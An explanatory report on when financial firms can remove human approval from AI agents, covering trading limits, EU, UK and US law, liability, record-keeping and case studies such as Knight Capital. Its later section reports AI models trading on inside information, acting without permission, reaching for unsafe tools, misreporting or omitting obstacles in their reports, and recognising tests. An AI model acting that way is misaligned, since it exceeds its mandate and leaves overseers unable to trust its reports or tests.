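The argument that people are too slow to step in is convincing for fast trading. Suppose a faulty agent sends 50 orders a second, each worth $20,000. If a person needs ten seconds to notice, understand the problem and stop the agent, it will have sent $10 million of orders. A $1 million cap on total orders would stop it after one second. But the argument is about high-frequency trading and doesn't justify removing an underwriter who has two days to consider a mortgage.

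A position cap restricts the loss on a share whether the cause is a bad price, a hacked agent or something nobody has imagined. The objection that limits catch only the failures someone foresaw applies more to narrow checks, such as one for misplaced zeros. Firms should therefore rely mostly on caps on total exposure.

Caps also have gaps, because they apply only to the quantities someone chose to measure. An agent might stay within every limit while holding $5 million in each of 20 companies that sell most of their output to the same carmaker. The carmaker's bankruptcy could hurt all 20 positions. An agent can also do harm by failing to act, such as by not selling a share that the mandate no longer allows, and a cap on activity won't prevent this. A person who reviews the whole portfolio each week has a reasonable chance of spotting either problem, though perhaps not before it causes a loss.

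The proposal for self-monitoring needs more caution. Suppose a separate monitor would catch 80% of an agent's errors. If the agent monitors itself, and half of its errors come from a misunderstanding that also affects its monitoring, it may catch none of that half and 80% of the rest, or 40% overall. It will also be confident about many of the errors it misses, so it won't refer them as ambiguous cases. A monitor built on a different model and different data should do better.

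Adaptive halts are useful because a price limit that suits a calm day will block sensible orders in a crisis. But a limit that loosens as prices become more volatile gives the agent more freedom just when AI wrong-way risk is greatest. Recent prices are also an imperfect guide to danger. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish between the risk that statistics can measure from past prices and the risk that traders create by reacting to one another, which is fully visible only under extreme stress.

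A firm can loosen one limit while tightening another. On a calm day it might accept prices within 2% of the last trade and allow positions of up to $5 million, so that a price move to the edge of that range would lose it at most $100,000. If it widens the range to 10% in a crisis, it can keep the same maximum loss by cutting the cap on new positions to $1 million.

The other main objection is that stopping may be expensive. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *C* the cost of letting a faulty system continue, and *H* the cost of stopping, including the risk of holding positions that no one is managing. The firm should stop the system when

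*q* × *C* > *H*.

If *C* is $2 million and *H* is $50,000, the firm should stop on any alarm with more than a 2.5% chance of being real. If half-finished hedges in a falling market raise *H* to $500,000, the firm should stop only when that chance exceeds 25%. The same alarm can therefore justify a full stop one day and a milder response when stopping would do more damage.

The firm can also lower *H* by first blocking orders that add risk while allowing those that reduce it, and by letting a simple, separate program maintain the hedges. The faulty agent should not choose which positions to reduce. This arrangement still relies on automatic controls, as *Illusion of Control* recommends, but a person decides what happens after the first few seconds. It resembles what Gong calls "bounded autonomy", in which AI carries out tasks within human decision processes and firm constraints. Gong considers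 this the most plausible arrangement in the near term.

The cap on the agent's position should depend partly on how quickly people can take over. A firm can measure this by switching the agent off on an ordinary day and timing how long its staff take to get a correct list of positions and be able to trade. Suppose this takes 40 minutes, and the share's price typically moves by 2% over a trading day of six and a half hours. If price changes are independent, a three-standard-deviation move in 40 minutes is about 1.9%, which would mean a loss of $96,000 on a $5 million position if the price moved against the firm. If the handover takes four hours, the loss rises to about $235,000, and the firm should either practise the handover more or lower the cap.

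## Where the law requires a human, and who answers for the decision

A firm that has set its limits and practised taking over from the AI may still have to keep human approval, because the law may require a person somewhere in the process. "Human oversight" can refer to three different legal demands. A law may require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, give the customer a right to reach a person afterwards, or make a particular firm or manager liable for the result, however the firm arrived at it.

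A law can impose any of these requirements without the others. A US lender can refuse a loan without human involvement, but it breaks the law if it gives the applicant false reasons.

### Loan decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

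Article 22 has wide exceptions. A lender may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, Article 22 often lets an applicant reach a person after the decision without requiring a person to approve it first.

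Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have no effective protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

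*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) takes the judgment to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The inference is reasonable, but the Court was ruling on an agency's score, not on what a lender's employee did with it. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in guidelines finalised in 2018, which say that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who has no real influence on the result.

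The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, avoids much of this argument. It gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person also took part. Applicants can ask for an explanation, give their views and have the lender review the decision. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

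The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse its output and stop it. A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to December 2, 2027.

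Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each loan, so a lender with a human on the loop could comply. AI-only execution is harder to reconcile with it. A lender might argue that watching approval rates and being able to halt the system count as effective oversight, even if nobody follows individual loans. No court has ruled on this yet.

### Loan decisions in Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms can fully automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, though tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention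 and contest the result.

US federal law has no general requirement that a person take part in a loan decision or reconsider it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and it must state the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

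### A refusal confirmed in four seconds

Suppose a lender's system recommends refusing a €10,000 loan. A clerk sees the score and the recommendation, and clicks "confirm" after four seconds.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the lender will want to say that a human made the decision. No law sets a minimum review time. Four seconds might be enough for a clerk to notice that an applicant is 16 years old, but it is not enough to weigh a credit file. Her record of reversals could help to settle whether she made the decisions. If she has reversed 300 of 10,000 proposed refusals, she has evidently influenced some of them. If she has reversed none, it matters whether she could see the file and had the authority to disagree.

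A refusal that counts as solely automated may still be lawful. The lender can argue that automation was necessary for the contract, or rely on consent, so long as it offers human intervention. But if the lender treated the click as human involvement and never told applicants about automated decisions or offered them a review, it has probably broken the law in every such case.

The clerk's click doesn't change the applicant's rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the system took part in the assessment either way. Under the AI Act, it will matter whether the lender trained the clerk and gave her real authority. In Britain, the lender would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful.

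In the United States, the law didn't require the lender to use the clerk, and she may introduce an error. If the system refused the loan because of a short credit history but she selects "insufficient income" from a menu of reasons, the lender has given the applicant a false reason. An automated notice might have avoided this.

Züger and colleagues also discuss a more cynical use of such clerks, in which a firm puts a person into an automated process so that there is someone to blame. These laws place their main duties on the lender, so blaming the clerk would not normally protect the lender from an applicant's claim, though the clerk might still lose her job.

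The lender would probably do better to stop having someone click to confirm each refusal, and instead pay for real reviews when applicants ask for them. Confirming 1,000 refusals at four seconds each takes 67 minutes. If 50 of those applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the lender would spend 12.5 hours, but someone would have read 50 files instead of none. The other 950 applicants would be no worse off.

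### Trading rules

Neither the US nor the EU generally requires a human to approve each trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, relies on automatic checks. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes in price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The firm and its chief executive are therefore answerable even when no person reviews an order.

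These checks protect the market and the broker much better than they protect a small customer. If a customer tells her agent to invest $500 and it invests $5,000, the order will pass because her account has enough money to cover it and its price and size are normal.

EU rules go further for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Such a firm must test its algorithms, be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and have both the trader in charge and a separate risk function monitor its trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The law therefore requires at least a human on the loop at these firms. But if an alert takes the full five seconds, an agent that sends 50 orders a second will have sent 250 before it appears, and those orders amount to AI-only execution even when the firm complies.

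FINRA's *GenAI*, in the regulator's 2026 oversight report, lists among the risks agents that act without human approval and agents that exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". An agent told to buy "something safe" stays within its actual authority but exceeds its intended authority if it buys a volatile share that its permissions allow. Software can enforce those permissions but can't reliably prevent purchases the owner didn't intend.

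FINRA suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. This suggestion does not create a new rule, and Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says the same of FINRA's later observations on agents. Under the existing rules, which still apply, a broker needs a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an equity trading algorithm to register as securities traders. The accountable human may therefore be someone who built the system and never sees an individual trade.

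| Rule | Must a person take part beforehand? | Can the customer reach a person afterwards? | Who is mainly answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if no exception applies | Yes, if the lender relies on contract or consent | The firm that controls the data processing |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | No | Yes | The lender |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Someone must oversee the system, but need not approve each loan | Article 14 gives no such right | The developer and the lender, each for its own duties |
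| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Generally no | Yes | The firm that controls the data processing |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | No, but the lender must give reasons | The lender |
| US market access rule | No | No | The broker, with its chief executive certifying the controls |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Someone must monitor in real time, but need not approve each trade | No | The investment firm |

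Investment advisers in the United States also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the client's best interest. It is less clear how far that duty lets an adviser delegate to an AI. Anderson (2026), in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets*, distinguishes two uses of an AI agent. Telling the agent to buy a fixed number of shares if the price reaches a certain level may only be an easier way to place an existing kind of order. Asking it to devise and carry out a strategy from overnight news gives it investment discretion, which raises questions about fiduciary duty, supervision and registration.

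Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division, has taken a cautious view of that second use. In January 2026, he said that AI able to execute its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Jarvis (2026) reports that in October the division's director told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", because guidance might be "too limited and too late". Neither speech is a rule, so an adviser who follows both has to work out how much human judgment is enough, and may not learn that the answer was wrong until an examination.

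### Who pays when a customer's agent is wrong

In the example above, the agent invested $5,000 instead of $500. If the share falls by 20%, the customer loses $1,000 instead of $100, and someone has to bear the extra $900.

Under the platforms' terms, that is almost always the customer. Finder, a comparison site, read the public disclosures of five companies that offer trading agents and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer:

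| Platform | Who bears the loss | Controls offered |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk of the agent's trades | Separate account, a notification for each trade, disconnection at any time |
| Public | The customer must judge whether the strategy is suitable and check the instructions | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, through Composer | The customer is treated as making the final decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules and can test them on past data |
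| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility for trading | Separate sub-account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| Webull | The customer must check orders and monitor positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions | No separate account described |

SoFi's terms treat the customer as the human in the loop for every trade, although she may only have approved the rules weeks earlier. Coinbase has a separate advice product, registered with the SEC as an investment adviser, that asks for approval before it acts, but customers still take full responsibility for their trading.

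Robinhood says its support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did. That could prove that the agent misread "$500", but under the terms the customer would still bear the loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) would not cover the loss either, because it replaces up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets when a broker fails and does not cover bad trades.

The terms can make customers bear market losses, but they can't remove the broker's own legal duties, because US securities law voids any contract clause that waives compliance with it. It is hard to say what those duties are when another company's agent makes the decision. For example, Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker recommends something to a retail customer, and the broker can argue that it recommended nothing.

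Foster and Sherman (2026), with five other House Democrats, wrote to the SEC about this problem on June 23. Their 13 questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They asked for answers by July 31, but nobody had reported a public reply when Finder wrote its comparison.

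The letter also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in 2025, and its examiners now review firms' use of AI under existing rules that apply to any technology, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination* (2026).

A customer who can't recover the $900 from the broker might try to recover it from the AI developer, but developers limit their liability too. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one large provider's commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The same article describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026. The bill would make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, so it probably wouldn't help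 someone whose agent bought too many shares.

### The British regulators' position

British regulators have been clearer about who is responsible. On October 30, 2026, the DRCF, a forum of the country's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for using them lawfully (Poultney, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), businesses should also consider how customers give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how customers can put it right. On November 16, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of firms that launch such agents.

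The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also published expectations for agentic AI in finance, which The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* summarises. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company supplies the AI. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the AI has and how they would control it under stress. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or arranges credit.

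This settles who answers to the regulator, but whether a customer gets her $900 back would depend on whether a regulated firm broke one of its duties. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which may give her a better argument than the American terms do. A firm would struggle to call the harm unforeseeable if it knew its agent sometimes misread amounts and offered no cap on trade size.

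According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA is not yet asking for new powers over AI but will extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Many firms have therefore not yet had to defend a decision that an agent made alone. Malcolm's *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) explains that the data protection regulator expects organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance continuously and plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

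### The verifiability gap

A firm that is answerable for a decision needs to be able to show how it was made. Han argues that this should limit what firms delegate to AI agents in the first place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A financial firm must be able to explain its important decisions and show how it produced them.
2. It can do this later only with the evidence it has kept.
3. With an AI agent, some of that evidence depends on outside companies, which may change or withdraw the model.
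4. So a firm should give an agent only as much authority as the evidence it keeps can support.

Han calls the shortfall the verifiability gap and defines it as

*G* = max(0, *R* − *V*),

where *R* is the verification that the delegated authority requires and *V* is the verification that the retained evidence allows. Both depend on who is asking and when. For instance, a bank's agent might refuse a business loan in January, and a federal examiner might ask for the exact reasons in July, after the provider has updated the model.

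Han also measures the gap in bits, the unit of information. Suppose a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, through different combinations of data and rules. The bank needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information to identify the right one. If its records only narrow the eight down to four, they supply 1 bit, leaving a gap of 2 bits. Only records about the process can reduce the gap, however many unrelated logs the bank keeps.

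The problem grows when several agents work in sequence. One agent may collect the applicant's documents, another may assess the risk, and a third may make the decision. If the first leaves out the fact that the applicant's income is seasonal, the third can give a fluent explanation that never mentions it. If there are five handoffs, and each independently has a 98% chance of leaving a complete record, the bank will have a complete record of the whole process for about 90% of decisions.

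A bank can close the gap by giving the agent less authority, recording more of what happens, or keeping an exact copy of the system. Better records are largely within the bank's control, but an exact copy often isn't because the model runs on the provider's computers. Han found that fixing the version of a hosted model doesn't preserve everything around it.

The first premise is the most doubtful because it combines two requirements. US law requires a lender to give the true reasons for a refusal, but Regulation B doesn't require it to rerun the decision. US banking regulators have guidance on managing model risk, but Han notes that the 2026 revision doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. A lender that accurately records the factors behind a refusal may therefore meet its legal duty even if nobody can reproduce the result. However, it is harder to show that the record is accurate without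 the original system.

Reproducible decisions can also be bad ones, since a lender that refused everyone would get the same result every time. In one of Han's experiments on real credit applications, a system gave perfectly repeatable results but no longer distinguished between applicants.

One objection is that people explain their decisions poorly too. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's past decision, and the reasons she gives for it may be wrong even if she is honest. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than they apply to one another.

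The objection is right that an agent shouldn't be banned because its reasoning can't be fully reconstructed, since the same test would ban loan officers. A fairer standard would be that the agent's record must be at least as good as a conscientious officer's file. That file shows what she looked at, whom she called and why she refused, and she wrote it before anyone complained. An agent can record the same things more completely and with almost no extra work.

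But the objection doesn't justify a missing record, and if the lender uses a model, that gap can affect every refusal the model has made. The lender can also question an officer about a case she remembers, but a model that has since been updated can only produce a new explanation.

A clerk who clicks through a decision in four seconds leaves the lender worse off on this point than an officer or a well-recorded agent would. Her click proves that a person was present, but she had no reasons of her own to write down, and the lender may have kept no other record because it believed she had made the decision. The simplest remedy is to have a hosted agent collect the documents and the lender's own scoring model make the decision. The lender can then store the inputs and the model version, and rerun the refusal when the applicant or an examiner asks.

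## What goes wrong when approval is removed too early

Good records also make it possible to judge whether a firm stopped requiring human approval too early, because they show what it knew at the time. A handover is premature if the firm does not yet have the evidence and controls to justify it, whatever the outcome. The judgment should also take into account what the firm could have learned with reasonable effort, because otherwise a firm could defend any handover by never testing anything.

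The outcome of a handover to AI-only execution is a poor guide to how well it was prepared, especially when the outcome is good. Suppose a well-prepared handover has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss in its first year, and a reckless one has a 10% chance. If an outsider thinks a handover is equally likely to be either kind, a year without a serious loss should raise the probability that it was well prepared only from 50% to 52%. A serious loss should lower it to 9%, which is a good reason to investigate the handover.

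### A reckless success and a careful failure

In February 2026 the software developer pashpashpash gave an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde control of $50,000 in cryptocurrency. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he writes that he had kept the agent away from money and other people for weeks, and then got bored. Within days it had a wallet, a social media account and the ability to trade by itself. He says he told the agent to have fun, while ForkLog says he asked it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million.

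Three days later, by the developer's account, the wallet held over $300,000, although the agent had also given away a fortune by mistake. The handover was still premature, because weeks without access to money had produced no evidence of how the agent would handle it, and nothing limited what the agent could send. The profit is also weak evidence of the agent's skill, since strangers had created a cryptocurrency in its name and directed the trading fees to its wallet.

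Jake Nesler, a software engineer, was more careful and gave his agent $100,000 of pretend money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026). The agent lost on a string of speculative trades in its first week. After he pushed it towards riskier trades, it gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%. Giving it real savings on that evidence would still be premature. If monthly returns typically differ from the index's by 5 percentage points in either direction, an agent with no skill would do at least this well in about 31% of months.

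Suppose a fund prepares properly before it removes approval. It tests an agent on 300,000 orders without a serious failure, which puts the failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. It caps the loss from any one failure at $100,000, and its staff practise taking over from the agent. In the fourth month of AI-only execution, the agent buys the wrong share and the fund loses $80,000.

This handover was not premature. Even if the true failure rate is one in 300,000, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day has a 57% chance of at least one failure in a year of 250 trading days. The fund had allowed for this risk. Reviewing every order at $10 each would have cost $2.5 million a year.

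After one failure in about 383,000 decisions, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about one in 81,000, which no longer meets the fund's own standard. If the fund carries on as before, it is making a new decision on weaker evidence, and that decision could be premature even though the original decision to remove approval was not.

### Faulty software with no effective stop

The US trading firm Knight Capital had years of experience with automated order routing but no control that could stop its router when it malfunctioned. As a result, the firm lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

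Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

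When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each of those minutes.

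People were watching throughout, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. But their monitor could not block orders, gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to any system. At the average pace of that morning, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second. If Knight had then lost the same proportion of its position as it actually did, about 7%, the error would have cost around $140,000.

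Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is sensible, but it depends on a correct diagnosis. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do that.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system without broadly considering whether others could send faulty orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, the SEC's first under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

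The router followed fixed rules and did not use AI, and Knight had no human approver to remove that summer. Knight moved too early by letting altered software trade without a second check or an automatic stop. A firm that uses AI makes the same mistake whenever it accepts a model update because of the old model's record. An AI agent's orders also usually pass through ordinary software like this router, and a fault there can ruin a firm even when the agent's decisions are good.

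### A wrong quantity

On February 22, 2026, a stranger asked the AI agent Lobstar Wilde for 4 Solana, a cryptocurrency holding worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. In a single transfer, the agent mistakenly sent its entire holding of the cryptocurrency named after it. The bot's own estimate of the loss, reported by Finder, was about $250,000, while the developer's is roughly $450,000.

The agent could not have sold the tokens for either figure, because it held about 5% of the tokens in existence and selling so many at once would have pushed the price down. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold some of them for about $40,000.

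Finder treats the error as a misread instruction, but the developer gives a more specific cause. The agent's session had crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit. Starting a new session erased the agent's working memory, including the fact that its wallet already held 52 million tokens, a gift from a stranger. The agent reread its old messages and resumed its habit of buying tokens to give away. It bought about $300 worth, looked at the balance only afterwards, and took the whole balance for the new purchase. In other words, it should have sent

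balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase,

but it sent only the first term, without subtracting the second.

A fund's agent could make the same mistake by buying 200 shares for one purpose and then selling all 50,000 in the account. Finder says that Lobstar Wilde had instructions to "make no mistakes", but these could not restore a missing balance. A separate program that took the quantity from the purchase record would have prevented the error, and a $1,000 cap on transfers would have blocked it. A human approver would probably have caught it too, since the request was for $320 and the payment was several hundred thousand dollars. Approval works best on errors like this one, so a firm that removes it needs at least to replace that protection.

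### Conditions outside the data

Banks speak of wrong-way risk when their exposure to a danger grows along with the danger. Danielsson and Uthemann mention an AI system that sets margins, the deposits that traders must put down when they trade with borrowed money. Such a system can increase risk by underestimating it. If prices have been calm and the system cuts the margin from 10% to 5%, a trader with $1 million can hold $20 million of shares instead of $10 million, and a 5% fall will wipe out the whole deposit instead of half.

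Their broader argument about AI wrong-way risk runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system that learns from data is reliable only where the data resemble the situation it faces.
2. Financial crises are rare, so the data contain few of them.
3. Each crisis differs in detail from the earlier ones.
4. Nobody knows in advance how the authorities will react, so the data can't contain that either.
5. The most important decisions arise in crises.
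6. So AI is least reliable when the decision matters most.

The third premise is consistent with crises having common causes. Danielsson and Uthemann trace all crises to heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system too opaque for anyone to see who is in trouble. But the route from these weaknesses to a crisis changes, partly because authorities guard against a repeat of the last one. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that crises emerge where the supervisors are not patrolling.

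The fourth premise is perhaps the strongest. Central banks deliberately keep their intentions vague, senior officials change, and even the officials in charge do not know what they will do until they see the circumstances. An AI system deciding on a Friday whether to sell a failing bank's bonds has to guess whether the government will rescue the bank over the weekend, and more price data will not settle that question.

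If heavy borrowing precedes every crisis, a system could cut its positions whenever borrowing is high, without knowing what will set the crisis off. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI can help identify stress, and cite evidence that it can produce more precise warnings of crises, though perhaps not of unprecedented ones. But borrowing can stay high for years, and a fund that sold at the first warning might lose its clients long before the crisis came.

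A more serious objection is that people fail in crises too. Danielsson and Uthemann agree that both humans and AI make more mistakes as events become rarer, and their 2025 paper claims only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors. For a firm, the question is then how the two compare. Let *a* be what the firm gains in an ordinary year by removing approval, and *b* the extra loss in a crisis year from having no approver. With one crisis year in 43, removing approval pays on average if

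42*a* > *b*.

If *a* is $2 million, *b* would have to be less than $84 million. Wrong-way risk means the AI's performance will probably fall in a crisis, but the approver's performance will fall as well, so this risk alone doesn't show how large *b* is, or even that it is above zero. The average is also not enough if *b* could bankrupt the firm.

There are some reasons to expect *b* to be positive. People can telephone a lender or an official, and they can change the objective from making a profit to staying solvent. They may also notice that a situation is new to them, while an AI system may give the kind of bad advice that Danielsson and Uthemann call "confident" when it has almost no relevant data. But people can be overconfident too, and in a crisis that lasts minutes they may not have time to use any of these advantages.

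Firms could also train models on simulated crises. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities simulate shocks and test how private AI systems respond. These tests would help expose a system that sells everything whenever prices fall by 10%. They would be less useful for showing that a system is safe, because the designer has to assume how the authorities and other traders will behave. If the central bank lends freely within two days in all 1,000 simulated crises, the system never encounters a slower or more limited response. A better simulation would vary the response, but nobody knows how likely each response is.

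Simulations therefore only partly make up for the missing data. In a crisis, instead of having a human approve every trade, the firm might do better to limit the AI to trades that reduce risk, or to switch to a simple rule that people chose beforehand.

### Acting outside the mandate

An AI system can also break rules to pursue its objective. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a 2023 test in which a language model told to make profits and obey the law traded on inside information.

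In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, over a related problem. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

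Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the same model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets an obstacle. This matters for handovers because persistence is one reason a firm would want to remove approval. Suppose an agent's usual route to the market fails while it is rebalancing a pension fund. A lazy agent would leave the portfolio half rebalanced, while an overly persistent one might send the order through another account it happens to have access to.

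OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says it is meant for tasks such as building financial models. Some problems remained. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documents, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version more often omit obstacles they met from reports on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating these omissions. Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it.

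These were general tests, so they don't show how often a trading agent would exceed its mandate. But they do affect what evidence a firm needs. If an agent might not report that it failed to buy half of a hedge, reviewers should work from the broker's records instead of the agent's report. And if an agent can tell a test from real trading, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that the firm can safely remove approval.

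### Why a handover is hard to reverse

Removing human approval too early is much more serious because firms often can't restore it quickly, since the people who gave it have left and those who remain are out of practice. The business may also have outgrown human review, even if it never dismissed anyone. A lender that uses AI to expand to 5,000 applications a day would need about 156 full-time underwriters to review them all at 15 minutes each.

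The lender's data change too. If a model wrongly refuses seasonal workers, the lender never sees them repay, and a new model trained on its loans may repeat the error. After a few years, the lender may also have no recent human decisions to compare with the model's. Danielsson and Uthemann warn about this dependence on AI advice, in which a firm may suspect that its system is getting worse but be unable to say what it would do instead.

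The difficulty of going back affects how much evidence a firm should demand at the start. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being good, in which case removing approval saves a lender $1 million a year for ten years. Otherwise the lender loses $3 million a year until it restores approval. Suppose also that one year of either real use or a careful trial is enough to reveal which kind of system it is. The expected gains are:

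| Choice | Expected gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, and restore approval after one year if the system is bad | 0.8 × $10m − 0.2 × $3m = $7.4m |
| Run a one-year trial first, and hand over only if the system is good | 0.8 × $9m = $7.2m |
| Hand over now, but need three years to restore approval | 0.8 × $10m − 0.2 × $9m = $6.2m |

The lender should hand over now if it can go back after a year, but it should run the trial first if it would need another two years to rebuild its team, even though the evidence about the system is the same in both cases. The gap between the first and last rows shows that, in this example, it is worth paying up to $1.2 million over the period to keep enough trained underwriters for a quick return.

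### Handing over too late

A firm can also make the opposite mistake of keeping human approval after it has the evidence and controls to justify removing it. In the example above, each further year of trials costs the lender an expected $800,000. A three-year trial would reduce the expected gain to $5.6 million, less than the lender would expect from removing human approval immediately with only a slow way to restore it.

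Unnecessary human decisions can reduce profit and harm borrowers, as well as adding wages and delay. At the large US auto lender, the machine's profit advantage was 2.7 percentage points. If that applied to $100 million of lending a year, each year of unnecessary human decisions would forgo $2.7 million in profit. The machine's borrowers were also less likely to default, so waiting would harm some people by giving them loans they could not repay. Other applicants may lose out because a loan officer favours people from the same place as them.

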